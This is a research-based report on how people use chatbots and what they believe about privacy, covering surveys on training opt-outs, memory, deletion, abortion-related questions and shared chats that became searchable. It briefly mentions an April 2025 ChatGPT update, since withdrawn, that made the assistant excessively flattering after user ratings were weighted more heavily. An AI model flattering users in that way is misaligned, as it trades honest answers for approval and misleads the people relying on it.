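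A chatbot is neutral in the sense that it has no vote, career or party membership, so the participants were right that it lacks some of the personal interests a commentator may have. But its answers aren't necessarily balanced. Companies train their models partly on the same news media that these participants wanted to escape, and developers then choose which answers to reward. Drawing on many sources doesn't guarantee balance either, because the answer still depends on how much each source counts. Only one participant, an American, asked about this. He or she wanted to know what percentage of an answer came from each outlet, and suggested an even split between Fox News and CNN, which would itself be an editorial choice.

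The user's wording can change the sources too. Gardner's researchers included questions that repeated the main attacks on Democratic candidates in ten close races. On these questions, reference sites such as Wikipedia and Ballotpedia fell from 18% of citations to 4%, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets rose to 8.3%. Some of this is reasonable, since a question about a recent accusation should draw on news reports. But two voters who ask about the same candidate in different words may get answers based on quite different sources, and both may think their answer is neutral.

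Some people turn to chatbots for advice as well as information. In the AP-NORC poll, 10% of adults had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. Bot Mutiny reports that four of the five chatbots NPR tested gave lists of candidates when reporters pressed for one, though OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of NPR's findings. A voter could treat such a list as a starting point, as she might a friend's suggestions. The list is more dangerous if she thinks its source is unbiased.

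Not all users trust chatbots. In Rainie's survey, 34% had used a language model for news or political information, and 21% had at some time felt manipulated by one. The survey does not show whether the perceived manipulation was political.

### A confidant or therapist

Many of the things people like about getting facts from a chatbot also make it easy to confide in. It is always available and doesn't get impatient. In CNTI's *Chatbot Experience*, one American who had struggled with a confusing website was glad Copilot had helped, and did not expect to admit the difficulty to another person. An Indian participant called a chatbot a "brother" or "guru" who put up with questions that would irritate friends and family. Others used the words "companion" and "confidant".

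Few people say they use chatbots mainly for companionship, but chatbots have so many users that even a small share is a great many people. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that more than a million people a week have conversations with ChatGPT that contain explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has just over 800 million weekly users, so that is roughly one in 800.

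The same research group had earlier interviewed 21 American adults who used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support at least once a month (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*). For these interviews, held in August and September 2024, the researchers left the word "privacy" out of their advertisements so as not to attract people who were unusually worried about it. Ten of the 21 participants said that professional help was too expensive or otherwise out of reach. One was a student who wanted a counsellor but was working part-time to pay her bills. Another was a transgender woman in a rural area with few therapists nearby and no friends to talk to.

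Seven of the 21 believed that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protected what they told the chatbot. HIPAA covers certain healthcare providers, insurers and the businesses that work for them, and most chatbot services fall outside it. One man reasoned that since a chatbot had a database of research, it should also have "all the same procedures and laws, like HIPAA". A woman remembered signing confidentiality forms with her therapists and assumed that the ChatGPT terms she had clicked through contained the same promise. Others did not make this mistake, including one who doubted that any law really protected such data and thought that telling a chatbot was riskier than telling a therapist.

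Seven out of 21 is a third, but the sample is far too small to give a national figure. Even if the researchers had picked these people at random from all such users, the result would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 17% to 55%. The interviews are more useful for showing how people come to make this mistake. Kwesi and colleagues argue that participants took human-like empathy as a sign of human-like accountability. A chatbot can produce a therapist's caring words without having a legal duty of confidentiality or a licence to lose.

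More Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support, according to Yam (2026) in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*. Kwesi and colleagues, however, cite a review of more than 35 studies that found moderate to large improvements in distress and depression. Those studies include programs designed for mental health, so the result may not apply to ordinary conversations with ChatGPT.

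Users' satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew report from August 2026 (Yam, 2026), found that people used chatbots to diagnose themselves and understand laboratory results, and that nearly all of those who used them for health found the information helpful. The woman with the ferritin result might well have found a reply helpful even if it wrongly called her result normal.

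### When an unplanned use is not a misunderstanding

Kwesi and colleagues write that people are "appropriating" chatbots for health and well-being, for which the systems were not designed. These users have not necessarily misunderstood the product, since companies sell general-purpose chatbots for general use, and an unplanned use can become an official one. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, after hundreds of millions of people had already been asking ChatGPT about their health. If designers' intentions were the test, asking ChatGPT about a blood test would have been a mistake only until that launch.

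Some people who confide in chatbots may be taking a risk, but they clearly understand the tool. One participant in the 2024 interviews said that sharing felt less safe the deeper she went into her feelings, but that "the benefits outweigh the risks". Another asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book, then discussed her own problems as if they belonged to the character.

It seems better to ask whether a user holds a false belief and would act differently if someone corrected it. The student who can't afford a counsellor and knows that no health privacy law covers her chats hasn't misunderstood anything. She has misunderstood if she names her employer only because she assumes the law covers them. The weakness of this test is that a person with nowhere else to go may keep using the chatbot in the same way whatever she learns, so her continued use doesn't show that she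 already understood the risk. Researchers have to ask people what they believe as well as watch what they do.

### A being that understands or feels

People were confiding in chatbots long before language models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a description of ELIZA, a program that could hold a typed conversation. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, swapped the pronouns and put what was left into a ready-made reply. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", it could answer "What makes you think I hate you" without any information about hatred or the user.

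Weizenbaum had his program ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can ask about almost anything without appearing ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes there is a reason for the question. The same reply would have looked foolish from a program posing as a travel agent. Whether a reply seemed sensible therefore depended largely on what users thought the program was for.

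In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum described how people became emotionally involved with his program ELIZA. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and surely knew that it was only a program, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. When he proposed recording people's conversations with ELIZA, they accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could produce delusions in normal people. That conclusion may be too strong, since his secretary might have wanted privacy just because she was typing something personal in front of her employer. Weizenbaum also relied on anecdotes and did not report how many users reacted this way.

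Recent surveys include counts, but the wording of their questions varies widely. The figures below come from Rainie's January 2025 survey of 500 American users.

| What users said | Share | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| The model is smarter than they are | 49% | A judgement of ability |
| It acts as if it understands them, at least some of the time | 40% | How it appears |
| It shows a capacity to think and reason, at least some of the time | 39% | A judgement of ability |
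| It seems to express empathy | 22% | How it appears |
| It seems to express sadness | 11% | How it appears |
| Language models will probably develop their own identity and goals within ten years | 40% | A forecast |

People can say that a chatbot seems sad without believing that it is, just as they can call music sad. The judgements of ability are different, and they aren't obviously mistaken, since current chatbots do better than most people on many written tasks.

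Two other surveys asked about experience more directly. *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) asked 300 American adults how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two-thirds thought this was at least slightly possible, and people who used ChatGPT more gave higher ratings. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, one in five American adults said that some existing AI systems were sentient, meaning able to feel. The first result is higher mainly because it counts everyone who did not choose the bottom of the scale. A person who thinks there is a 2% chance that ChatGPT feels something would be counted in the two-thirds but would probably not say yes to the second question.

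Everyday language is even less reliable evidence of what people believe. Nearly all of CNTI's participants talked about chatbots in human terms. One, who understood the technology very well, said that "AI don't got feelings" but still typed "please" and "thank you". A few people resisted the habit. One American described a chatbot as an "excellent companion" for searching the internet, but not as a human friend.

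Experts disagree about whether machines could be conscious, so not every belief in machine consciousness should be counted as an error. Some theories hold that consciousness depends on how a system processes information, in which case a computer could in principle have it. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) drew a list of indicators from such theories. They judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. Others, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, think that consciousness probably depends on features of living bodies, which would exclude chatbots however well they converse. Experts also disagree about whether chatbots understand what they say. CNTI says that chatbots answer from patterns and "not based on reasoning", a description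 many AI researchers would reject.

What a chatbot writes about its own feelings does little to settle the dispute. A model trained on human writing has learned how people describe sadness, and developers train it further on how to answer questions about itself, so it could claim or deny feelings without having any experience. Inferring feeling from the warmth of a reply alone is the clearer mistake, since ELIZA could prompt that inference with a few keywords and a list of templates.

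People can also confide in a chatbot without believing it has feelings. A participant in the 2024 interviews felt safer telling ChatGPT about traumatic experiences because it "isn't an actual person" and would not judge her.

### A product that has to earn money

A chatbot is a company's product, but most users don't pay for it. In Rainie's survey, 80% used only free versions. The other 20% had a paid subscription, but an employer or someone else usually covered it, and 4% of users paid for one themselves. Replies cost money to produce, so the company needs money from subscribers, investors, advertisers or its other businesses.

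Advertising has become a larger part of the chatbot business. Microsoft has shown advertisements in its chatbot since 2023, and Google places them in its AI search answers. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan. It said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let advertisers influence the answers. In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its assistant to help choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of advertising.

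Many of CNTI's participants liked chatbots because the answers came without the advertisements, sidebars and paywalls of ordinary websites, a view that these changes have made partly out of date. One participant feared that a chatbot might promote particular products without disclosing a financial interest. A paid recommendation hidden inside an answer would be much harder to spot than a labelled advertisement below it, though OpenAI's stated rules forbid this. Hidden promotion could affect many people, since 57% of Rainie's users had asked a language model about products and services.

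Participants in the 2024 mental health interviews disagreed about the companies' motives. One man trusted a chatbot more than a therapist because of the therapist's "greed factor", his term for the habit of requiring another paid appointment. He overlooked the chatbot company's own interest in having him return. Another participant assumed, without giving evidence, that the company behind ChatGPT was probably selling what she wrote so that others could target her "purchasing power".

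How a company makes money affects whether it gains from longer conversations. With advertising, each extra message can be another chance to show an ad. With a flat monthly subscription, each extra message costs the company money, though a subscriber who has grown attached to the chatbot is more likely to renew. A company can also encourage attachment unintentionally. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, and said that giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Several of CNTI's participants enjoyed compliments such as "great question". None of the surveys above covered whether users knew that their approval could help produce the praise.

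## What do users believe happens to what they type?

Most regular chatbot users are unsure what happens to their conversations. In a British survey from mid-2024, about a third of weekly users knew that companies trained new models on people's messages, and one in seven knew that they could refuse. People who do hold a belief are often wrong. Some expect deleting a conversation to remove what a model has already learned from it, while others assume that a question about abortion is sent directly to the police.

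### What companies do with chats

King and colleagues compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the American chatbot market. The table shows the policies as of May 2025, plus a change Anthropic announced that August. Companies revise these policies often, so current settings may differ from those in the table.

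| Company and chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Training opt-out | How long it keeps chats | People review chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Apparently | Not specified | Indefinitely | Possibly |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, from September 2025 | Yes | 5 years, or 30 days for users who opt out | Not specified |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Unclear | 18 months by default, or 3 years for reviewed chats | Yes |
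| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified | Indefinitely | Not specified |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | For a limited time | Not specified |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Indefinitely | Yes |

In these entries, "indefinitely" means that the company has no schedule for deleting old chats. Even the companies with a schedule appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training, so King and colleagues relied on a notice in the chatbot that Amazon might review and keep users' conversations to improve its AI models. Their findings on Google's opt-out are inconsistent, because their table lists one but their text says Google gave no clear route to it.

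People may still read the chats when human review is "not specified." Contractors who reviewed conversations for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information identifying users, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they saw.

What happens to a message can also depend on the company and the type of account. Microsoft excluded uploaded files, such as laboratory reports, from training, but Google might use them. Companies usually left business customers' chats out of training unless the customer agreed. An employee who learns this at work could easily assume that her personal account has the same protection.

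A correct belief can also go out of date. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained only on chats from users who had agreed to it. Advertising, which King and colleagues did not compare, has changed even more since their research. Meta now uses chats to choose ads, and ChatGPT now shows ads.

King and colleagues had to read 28 documents to find all this out, including six from OpenAI alone, and few users will do the same.

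### Training, and how to refuse it

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, started with a sample of 3,270 British adults in June and July 2024. The sample matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity, but everyone came from Prolific, the paid research website that Enock and Margetts also used. About 36% used a chatbot at least weekly, and 906 of them completed the main survey and passed its quality checks.

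Of the 906 people, 35.8% knew that the company behind their chatbot used their messages to build new versions, 10.5% thought it did not, and 53.8% said they did not know. The company did use messages this way for most of them, since 93% used ChatGPT. Only 14.1% knew that they could opt out, while 9.4% thought they could not and 76.5% did not know. So most people without the right answer had no belief, or none they were willing to commit to, rather than a false one.

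Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 British adults who used a chatbot at least monthly. Like Kwesi and colleagues, they recruited through Prolific without mentioning privacy. Of the 211, 28.9% knew about the training opt-out and 7.1% (15 people) had used it.

Not knowing about the opt-out explains much of that low figure, but not all of it. Even if all 15 people who opted out were among the 61 who knew they could, three-quarters of those 61 had not done so. Many probably saw no need. When Malki and colleagues described a company training its models on a user's chats, 74% were only a little concerned or not concerned at all. People who used several chatbots, and people who used them for work, were more likely to have opted out, but we can't learn much about who opts out from only 15 people.

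### Why did three-quarters say they had thought about training?

Before taking the survey by Malki and colleagues, 75.8% of respondents had thought about companies training on chats. This is more than twice the share who knew about it in Grosse and Ebert's survey, but the two questions were quite different.

| | Grosse and Ebert | Malki and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 906 weekly users | 211 users, at least monthly |
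| Have a degree | 70% | 71% |
| Aged 55 or over | 27% | 12% |
| Question about training | Does the company use your inputs to build a better version? | Had you ever thought about this scenario, or a similar one? |
| Possible answers | Yes, no, don't know | Yes, no |
| Answered yes | 35.8% | 75.8% |
| Question about the opt-out | Is it possible to opt out? | Which of these features did you know about? |
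| Knew about the opt-out | 14.1% | 28.9% |

Someone who once wondered whether ChatGPT learned from her messages, and never found out, would answer "yes" when Malki and colleagues asked if she had thought about it and "I don't know" when Grosse and Ebert asked if it happens. Both results could be right for the same population. If 35.8% knew about training and about six in ten of the rest had wondered about it, 75.8% would have thought about it.

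The rest of Malki and colleagues' questionnaire may have raised the figure further. In a trial run, some participants did not know what model training was, so the researchers added a definition at the start. Respondents then saw training mentioned in a question about what they had done to protect their privacy, in another about features they knew, and on a picture of a settings page. By the time they had to say whether they had thought about training before, it must have seemed familiar.

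The scenario was also broad, because it described a company using chats to "train and improve" its models. Malki and colleagues suspect that many respondents took this to mean ordinary product improvement. The respondents' answers about concern support this. Only 9% were quite or very concerned about training, compared with 42% for a skilled user forcing a chatbot to reveal other people's chats and personal data. This can happen when a model trains on chats and memorises parts of them. People who worry about such leaks but not about training have probably not connected the two.

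Differences between the samples explain less of the gap, since education levels were almost identical. Malki and colleagues' group was younger, which may have raised the figure somewhat, but it also included more occasional users. With 211 people, the margin of error is about six percentage points, far less than the 40-point gap. Awareness may have grown between the surveys, but to account for the whole gap it would have had to double in little more than a year.

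The 35.8% figure is therefore the better estimate of how many regular users knew about training in mid-2024. The share who knew about the opt-out was probably between 14% and 29%, since people shown a list of features can easily tick one that only sounds familiar.

### What people expect the delete button to do

Malki and colleagues showed respondents the settings page of a fictional chatbot called ConvoGenie, modelled on real ones, and asked what would happen if they used its privacy options. 54% correctly answered that opting out of training would stop the company from using their data in future, but that the model would keep what it had already learned. 36% thought that opting out would also remove what the model had learned. The remaining 10% thought the company would keep training on their data anyway.

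Like the Searchlight survey, this one had no "don't know" option, so some people were probably guessing. If their guesses were split evenly among the three answers, at least 44% of the sample knew the correct one, and at least 26% really believed that opting out applies retroactively.

The questions about deletion asked when each result would occur.

| Expected result | Immediately | Within days | Later | Never |
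|---|---|---|---|---|
| *After deleting all chats* | | | | |
| The chats are permanently gone | 76.4% | 11.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| The model loses what it learned from them | 31.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 47.4% |
| *After deleting the account* | | | | |
| The model loses what it learned from the chats | 33.1% | 12.8% | 8.1% | 46.0% |

About 43% expected deleting their chats to change the model within days, but deletion removes only the stored copy. The few who answered "later" may have had a better reason, since the company can train its next model without the deleted chats and will eventually retire the old one. But that would replace the model, and the question was about removing patterns from the existing one.

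Three-quarters of people also expected the stored copy of a deleted chat to disappear for good immediately, although removal can take weeks. This error is probably harmless for most users, but it matters to someone who deletes a chat because she expects another person to demand it next week.

In the survey, 31% of respondents had deleted chats, the most common protective step. Deleting a chat hides it from anyone who later opens the account and can keep it out of future training. But a user who deletes her chats once a year, and thinks this also removes what the model has learned from them, may see no reason to opt out of training. Opting out would keep her chats from being used for training in the months before she deletes them.

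### Who might be reading

In the same survey, 39.8% had thought about the possibility that a company's staff might read chats. This question had the same wording as the one about training, so the figure probably overstates how many people knew that this happens. After the researchers described the idea, 91% considered it possible. It hasn't occurred to most people that companies might read their chats, but few seem to believe it is impossible.

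Only a quarter of participants were quite or very concerned about staff reading chats, and only 29% about the authorities using them as evidence in a criminal case. Commercial uses worried many more people. Just over half (52%) were quite or very concerned about a scenario in which a company sold insights from a user's health questions to advertisers, and 59% about one in which conversations about budgeting lowered a user's credit score. Only a fifth had ever thought about the credit scenario, which the researchers included as a possibility, not as a known practice of chatbot companies.

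These answers suggest that many people judge a loss of privacy by the harm it could cause them. A stranger who reads that someone has low iron and soon forgets it does little harm, but a lender or insurer with the same information could cost that person money.

### Where people think the memory is

The memory feature is perhaps the hardest part of a chatbot to understand, because "memory" could also mean the earlier turns of a conversation or what the model learned in training.

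Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. (In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, software finds stored text and adds it to what the model receives.) Most were in their early twenties, and many had studied engineering or computing. Their ideas about how the memory worked fell into four groups.

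| What people thought memory was | What they would expect | How accurate it is |
|---|---|---|
| Something that lasts for one conversation | A new chat starts with nothing | True of the earlier turns, but not of saved notes |
| Further training of the model | Their words become part of what the model tells everyone | Wrong about memory, though the company may train on the same chat |
| A summary or selection of what they had typed | Some facts about them go into a separate store | Close to how saved notes work |
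| No clear idea | Nothing in particular | |

People with the first idea could easily feel too safe. If the woman with the blood test starts a new chat to ask about holiday insurance, she may expect nothing about her health to carry over, but the model could still receive a note that she "has low iron". Some participants started new chats on purpose when the chatbot kept following a bad instruction, which works only if the software hasn't saved that instruction as a note. Participants had also used other chatbots, such as the Chinese service Kimi. Some of these may not have saved notes at the time, so the idea may have been correct for them.

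The second idea leads to the opposite error. One participant thought the company might relabel past chats and put them into the model, and worried that it had been training on them from the start. The software supplies a saved note only in the user's own conversations, and the user can delete it. If the note were trained into the model instead, it could affect what strangers saw, and the user could not remove it. The worry about training is reasonable, but training is separate from memory and has its own setting. Turning off one does not necessarily turn off the other.

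Technical knowledge did not reliably help. One participant who worked on AI research had never used the memory function. Another mentioned neural networks and large numbers of parameters but admitted he was unclear on the specifics. A software engineering student gave the most accurate description, and thought the chatbot analysed a conversation, extracted the points it needed and stored them in a separate "memory".

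### What ChatGPT saved without being told to

Some users think a chatbot saves a fact only when they ask it to. In early 2026, OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT's memory encouraged this belief by telling users that they were in control and could teach the chatbot something new just by saying it. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) compared this description with what the software did, using complete ChatGPT histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan had donated for research in February 2026. They analyzed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users and found memory records for 766 of those users.

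ChatGPT saved 95.4% of 7,051 records without a request from the user. The researchers checked the user's message just before each record for requests such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for spelling mistakes.

The true share of automatic saves may be a little lower, because a search for words like "remember" could miss requests such as "from now on, call me Ana." The search also looked only at the latest message and did not cover Nigerian languages such as Hausa. Still, these gaps would have to be enormous for automatic saving to be the exception.

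OpenAI had partly disclosed this on its help page. A version that Zaman and Hoque reproduce from earlier research stated that ChatGPT might save details without being asked, and that OpenAI had trained it not to save sensitive information unless asked. A careful reader would have known about automatic saving, but might have relied too much on the statement about sensitive information.

The share of the saved information that was about health is less certain. Zaman and Hoque used a language model to classify the records, and it found a health disclosure in 41% of them. It also rated 82% as carrying no health privacy risk, which conflicts with the first result because that rating should mean that a record contains no personal health data. Most of the supposed disclosures were details such as age, gender or occupation. Without these, about 16% of the records contained health information, such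 as a symptom, a diet or the name of a clinic. Zaman and Hoque also instructed the model to assume that anyone who mentioned a symptom was talking about themselves, which would sometimes be wrong.

A saved note can make a passing problem look permanent. In one example, which the researchers altered to protect the user, a question about a cough became a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The woman with low iron might recover after taking tablets for three months, but the note would stay the same.

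On the other hand, only about one conversation in 25 produced a memory record, so users who imagine that ChatGPT made a permanent note of everything they typed would also have been wrong. (The conversations themselves remained in their accounts.)

The audit measured what the software saved but not what users expected it to save. Zaman and Hoque often write as though the donors believed their disclosures would stay within one chat, but they base this on interviews with other people. Some donors may have known about the notes and liked them. ChatGPT sometimes displays a message when it updates its memory, but it did not do so every time in the researchers' own tests.

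OpenAI has since changed the feature so that, by September 2026, ChatGPT showed users a summary of its memory by default instead of the separate entries, though they could switch back to the older system. A summary is quicker to read, but users may have more trouble finding a particular sentence they want to remove.

### What people keep out of their chats

Few people know exactly what companies do with chats, but most treat them as sensitive to some degree. Malki and colleagues asked how willing people would be to share 12 kinds of information if it were relevant to their task. Ninety-three percent were not at all willing to share banking details. The figure was 70% for personal photographs, 66% for contact details, 48% for work documents and 33% for information about relationships, but only 21% for health information and 14% for sexual orientation.

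The order makes sense if people are thinking about fraud, since a thief can use a card number more easily than a diagnosis. It also reflects what chatbots are good for, since they can't interpret a ferritin test without the result but hardly ever need a card number to answer a question.

Grosse and Ebert found similar limits in what people reported doing. At work, at least 92% never shared passwords, passport numbers or bank details with a chatbot. In their free time, 37% said they did not use it with sensitive information at all, and another 13% always edited such information first. But 26% never edited anything. These figures probably overstate how careful people are, because people may not notice when they share something sensitive. Grosse and Ebert give the example of a user who asks what to do about depression and may not realise that the question itself discloses sensitive information.

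Keeping names and numbers out of a chat protects users, but less than some of them think. One of Malki and colleagues' participants believed that chatbots "can't threaten your privacy" as long as you keep personal things to yourself. But the company usually has an email address for the account, and few participants had signed up with an anonymous one. Ordinary details can also identify someone when combined. If a woman mentions her town, her job and her pregnancy in three separate chats, her colleagues could probably recognise her from them, even if she never typed her name.

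Other participants had stopped trying to protect their data. One said that people who avoid chatbots are "still hoovered up as a data point". This is privacy resignation, the belief that nothing one does will protect one's data. Malki and colleagues describe it as one response to privacy cynicism, a mixture of uncertainty, distrust of companies and powerlessness. Other cynical participants became more careful. The participant quoted above had a point about training data, which companies also collect from the public web. But people can still keep a private question out of a chatbot's records by avoiding the chatbot or by not asking it that question.

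### Questions about pregnancy and abortion

False beliefs about privacy could be especially harmful to people who ask chatbots about abortion in the United States, where some states have banned it since the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it in 2022. For *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 women and four non-binary people who had asked chatbots about sexual or reproductive health. Half lived in states that banned abortion and half in states where it was legal.

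All 18 users were unsure about some part of what companies did with their data. Two thought the company collected only their conversations, not account details or technical information such as IP addresses. Two were wrong about who owned ChatGPT, and one of them called it "the Google ChatGPT". A user who believes this might look for answers in Google's privacy policy, which doesn't cover ChatGPT.

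Fifteen of the 18 American participants thought the company would probably keep copies of anything they deleted, whereas 88% of respondents to Malki and colleagues' British survey expected deleted chats to be gone for good within days. This may be partly because an hour's conversation about reproductive health and privacy gives people more reason to be suspicious than a ten-minute survey about an invented app. The Americans were too pessimistic if they meant that companies keep every deleted chat forever, but companies do keep some, and users have no way to check what has happened to theirs. Some participants also wrongly thought they could delete a chat by closing the browser or asking the chatbot to do it. Closing the browser leaves the whole conversation in the user's account.

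Half of the participants worried about government surveillance of sensitive chats. Several imagined that the software would detect certain words, determine that the user was in a state such as Texas, and flag the conversation as criminal. One woman in Tennessee said people there should assume that such data were "going straight to the authorities". Kaleva and colleagues report no evidence of such automatic reporting. Companies can, however, hand over particular chats in response to a legal demand, which six participants also mentioned. Automatic reporting would expose everyone who asked about a sensitive topic, while a legal demand normally begins with a suspect or an investigation.

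Assuming the worst can still be reasonable for someone who could be prosecuted if she is wrong, since overestimating the risk only means losing a convenient source of information. Participants seemed to reason this way. Most were comfortable asking about periods or the menopause, but 12 became more cautious about abortion. Only two of the nine in states with an abortion ban had asked a chatbot about abortion or said they would.

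Twelve participants feared that companies would sell their data, and some described advertisements related to their chats as creepy. A company can use chats to choose advertisements without giving the chats to the advertiser, as a supermarket can print coupons based on a customer's past shopping, so such advertisements do not prove a sale. But they may be as unwelcome as a sale to a user who shares a screen with her family.

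Some participants shared a great deal despite their worries. One woman in Ohio, where abortion was legal, described her bleeding during an abortion at home and asked when she should be concerned. Another, in Indiana, which had a ban, gave her location to find clinics for a friend. Only three of the 18 had used their chatbot's privacy settings. Fifteen relied on withholding information, and so lost some of the detail that made the answers useful.

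Users sometimes decided not to ask a question at all. A woman in Tennessee wanted to ask Copilot about miscarriage but didn't because she did not want to share that information. It is hard to say whether she was mistaken, because Microsoft's policy in 2025 allowed it to train on such a question unless she opted out, but the company also promised to remove names and other identifying details first.

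## What has happened when users were wrong about privacy?

Since late 2022, several hundred thousand chatbot conversations have become public, mostly after users pressed a share button. Many of those users probably expected only a friend or colleague to see them. Other people correctly understood what happened to their chats until a company changed its policy or a court overrode a company's promise. Only the people who misread a button clearly misunderstood the product.

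### A browser extension that shared too widely

ShareGPT was a Chrome extension that people used to share their ChatGPT conversations. It also displayed those conversations on a website, and 50,496 of them, from December 2022 to March 2023, became a public dataset.

Zhang and colleagues, who asked users to draw how a chatbot works, also studied this dataset. Software that searches for personal details flagged about 30,000 of the conversations. The number that actually contained private information is probably lower, because such software may also flag names that aren't private, such as a famous author's. The researchers then read 200 conversations, favouring those with many flagged details. They found personal information about the users and about other people, who may not have known about the conversation. Some users revealed more and more as ChatGPT asked for it.

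Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who used the ShareGPT extension may not have expected it to make their conversations public, though the researchers did not ask them. These users presumably installed it to share their conversations with someone, so they probably underestimated how many people would read them.

Researchers and developers have since used the dataset to train other models. Opting out of training at OpenAI would not have prevented this, because the opt-out binds only OpenAI. Taking a conversation off the website would not have removed it from copies others had already downloaded.

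### "Keep this private"

In April 2025 Meta released an app for its chatbot, Meta AI, with a "discover" feed of conversations that other users had posted. By June the feed included a request for advice on bowel movements and a question about whether a relative could be liable for an employer's unpaid taxes, according to Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'*. One man had added "keep this private" to posts that were already public, which is unusually direct evidence that he misunderstood how the feed worked.

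Meta AI kept chats private unless the user chose to post them, and Meta pointed out that posting took several steps. But most other leading chatbots had no public feed, so people who had used them had no reason to expect one. The security expert Rachel Tobac argued that Meta's app did not match people's settled idea of what a chatbot does. Graphic Online's *Meta AI searches made public* quoted an expert who said some posts were also easy to trace to the user's social media accounts.

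Meta then added a warning that posts are "public and visible to everyone", though it seemed to appear only the first time a person posted. Text conversations also became rarer in the feed. The Mozilla Foundation's petition *Meta* (2025) called on the company to notify people who had already posted, which would have reached those who never noticed their mistake. The app had a setting that made all of a user's posts private at once, but people who didn't know they had posted anything had no reason to look for it.

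### Shared links that turned up in Google

Suppose the woman with the blood test wants her sister to see the chatbot's reply. She presses "share", and the service puts a copy of the conversation on a web page with an address too long to guess. Her sister and anyone else who gets the address can read the page, but the rest of the woman's account stays private. The page is less private if search engines list it, and this has varied between chatbots.

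| Chatbot | When people noticed | What made a shared chat searchable | Chats found in Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Summer 2025 | The user ticked a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable" | More than 4,500 by one count, almost 100,000 by another |
| Grok | August 2025 | The user pressed "share" | Nearly 300,000 by one count, more than 370,000 by another |
| Claude | July 2026 | Unclear, though Anthropic says it gave search engines no list of shared chats | No published count |

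ChatGPT's users had the most warning. The box was unticked by default, with a note beneath it that ticking it allowed the chat "to be shown in web searches". The software developer Simon Willison nevertheless defends the people who misunderstood it (Willison, 2025, *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences*). They had to know that "web searches" meant Google and other search engines, and that a website can choose which of its pages those search engines list. Many people also click through any dialog box that is in their way. Willison adds that hardly anyone would want a personal chat to appear in Google, so a sensible person might conclude that the option meant something else.

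OpenAI first defended the label as "sufficiently clear", according to *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (2025). It soon removed the option, and its head of security said the feature had given people too many chances to share things by accident. The lower count of 4,500 comes from Fortune (2025). Some of those users may have meant to make their chats public, but nobody seems to have asked them.

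Forbes (2025) reported that when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, pressed "share", their conversations became available to search engines without any warning. BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results* describes users asking for a secure password, meal plans for losing weight and answers about medical conditions. Users who thought "share" meant sharing only with whoever received the link were wrong, but they were using the word in its ordinary sense, and the fault lay mostly with the design.

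The Claude links appeared almost a year after OpenAI withdrew its checkbox. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reports that members of a Reddit forum found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared chats. Some reportedly contained names, addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic replied that nobody could guess or discover the links unless users shared them, and that sharing a chat makes it public. This is plausible, because a search engine can find an unlisted page once someone posts its address on a public site. But a user who sends a link to one person can't control where that person posts it. The search phrase soon stopped working, but many of the pages still opened for anyone who had the address.

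Mireshghallah and Li found that in 2025, users who had opted out of training still allowed OpenAI to train on a whole conversation if they gave a reply in it a thumbs up or down. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought that feedback only told the company whether an answer was good.

Sometimes a conversation reaches another company when the user has only pressed "send", and nothing on the screen shows it. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) studied the network traffic of the 20 most popular chatbots. According to a summary by the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), three of them sent readable conversation text to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay what visitors did. One service connected to 13 advertising networks in a single session, although a connection does not prove that a network received the conversation.

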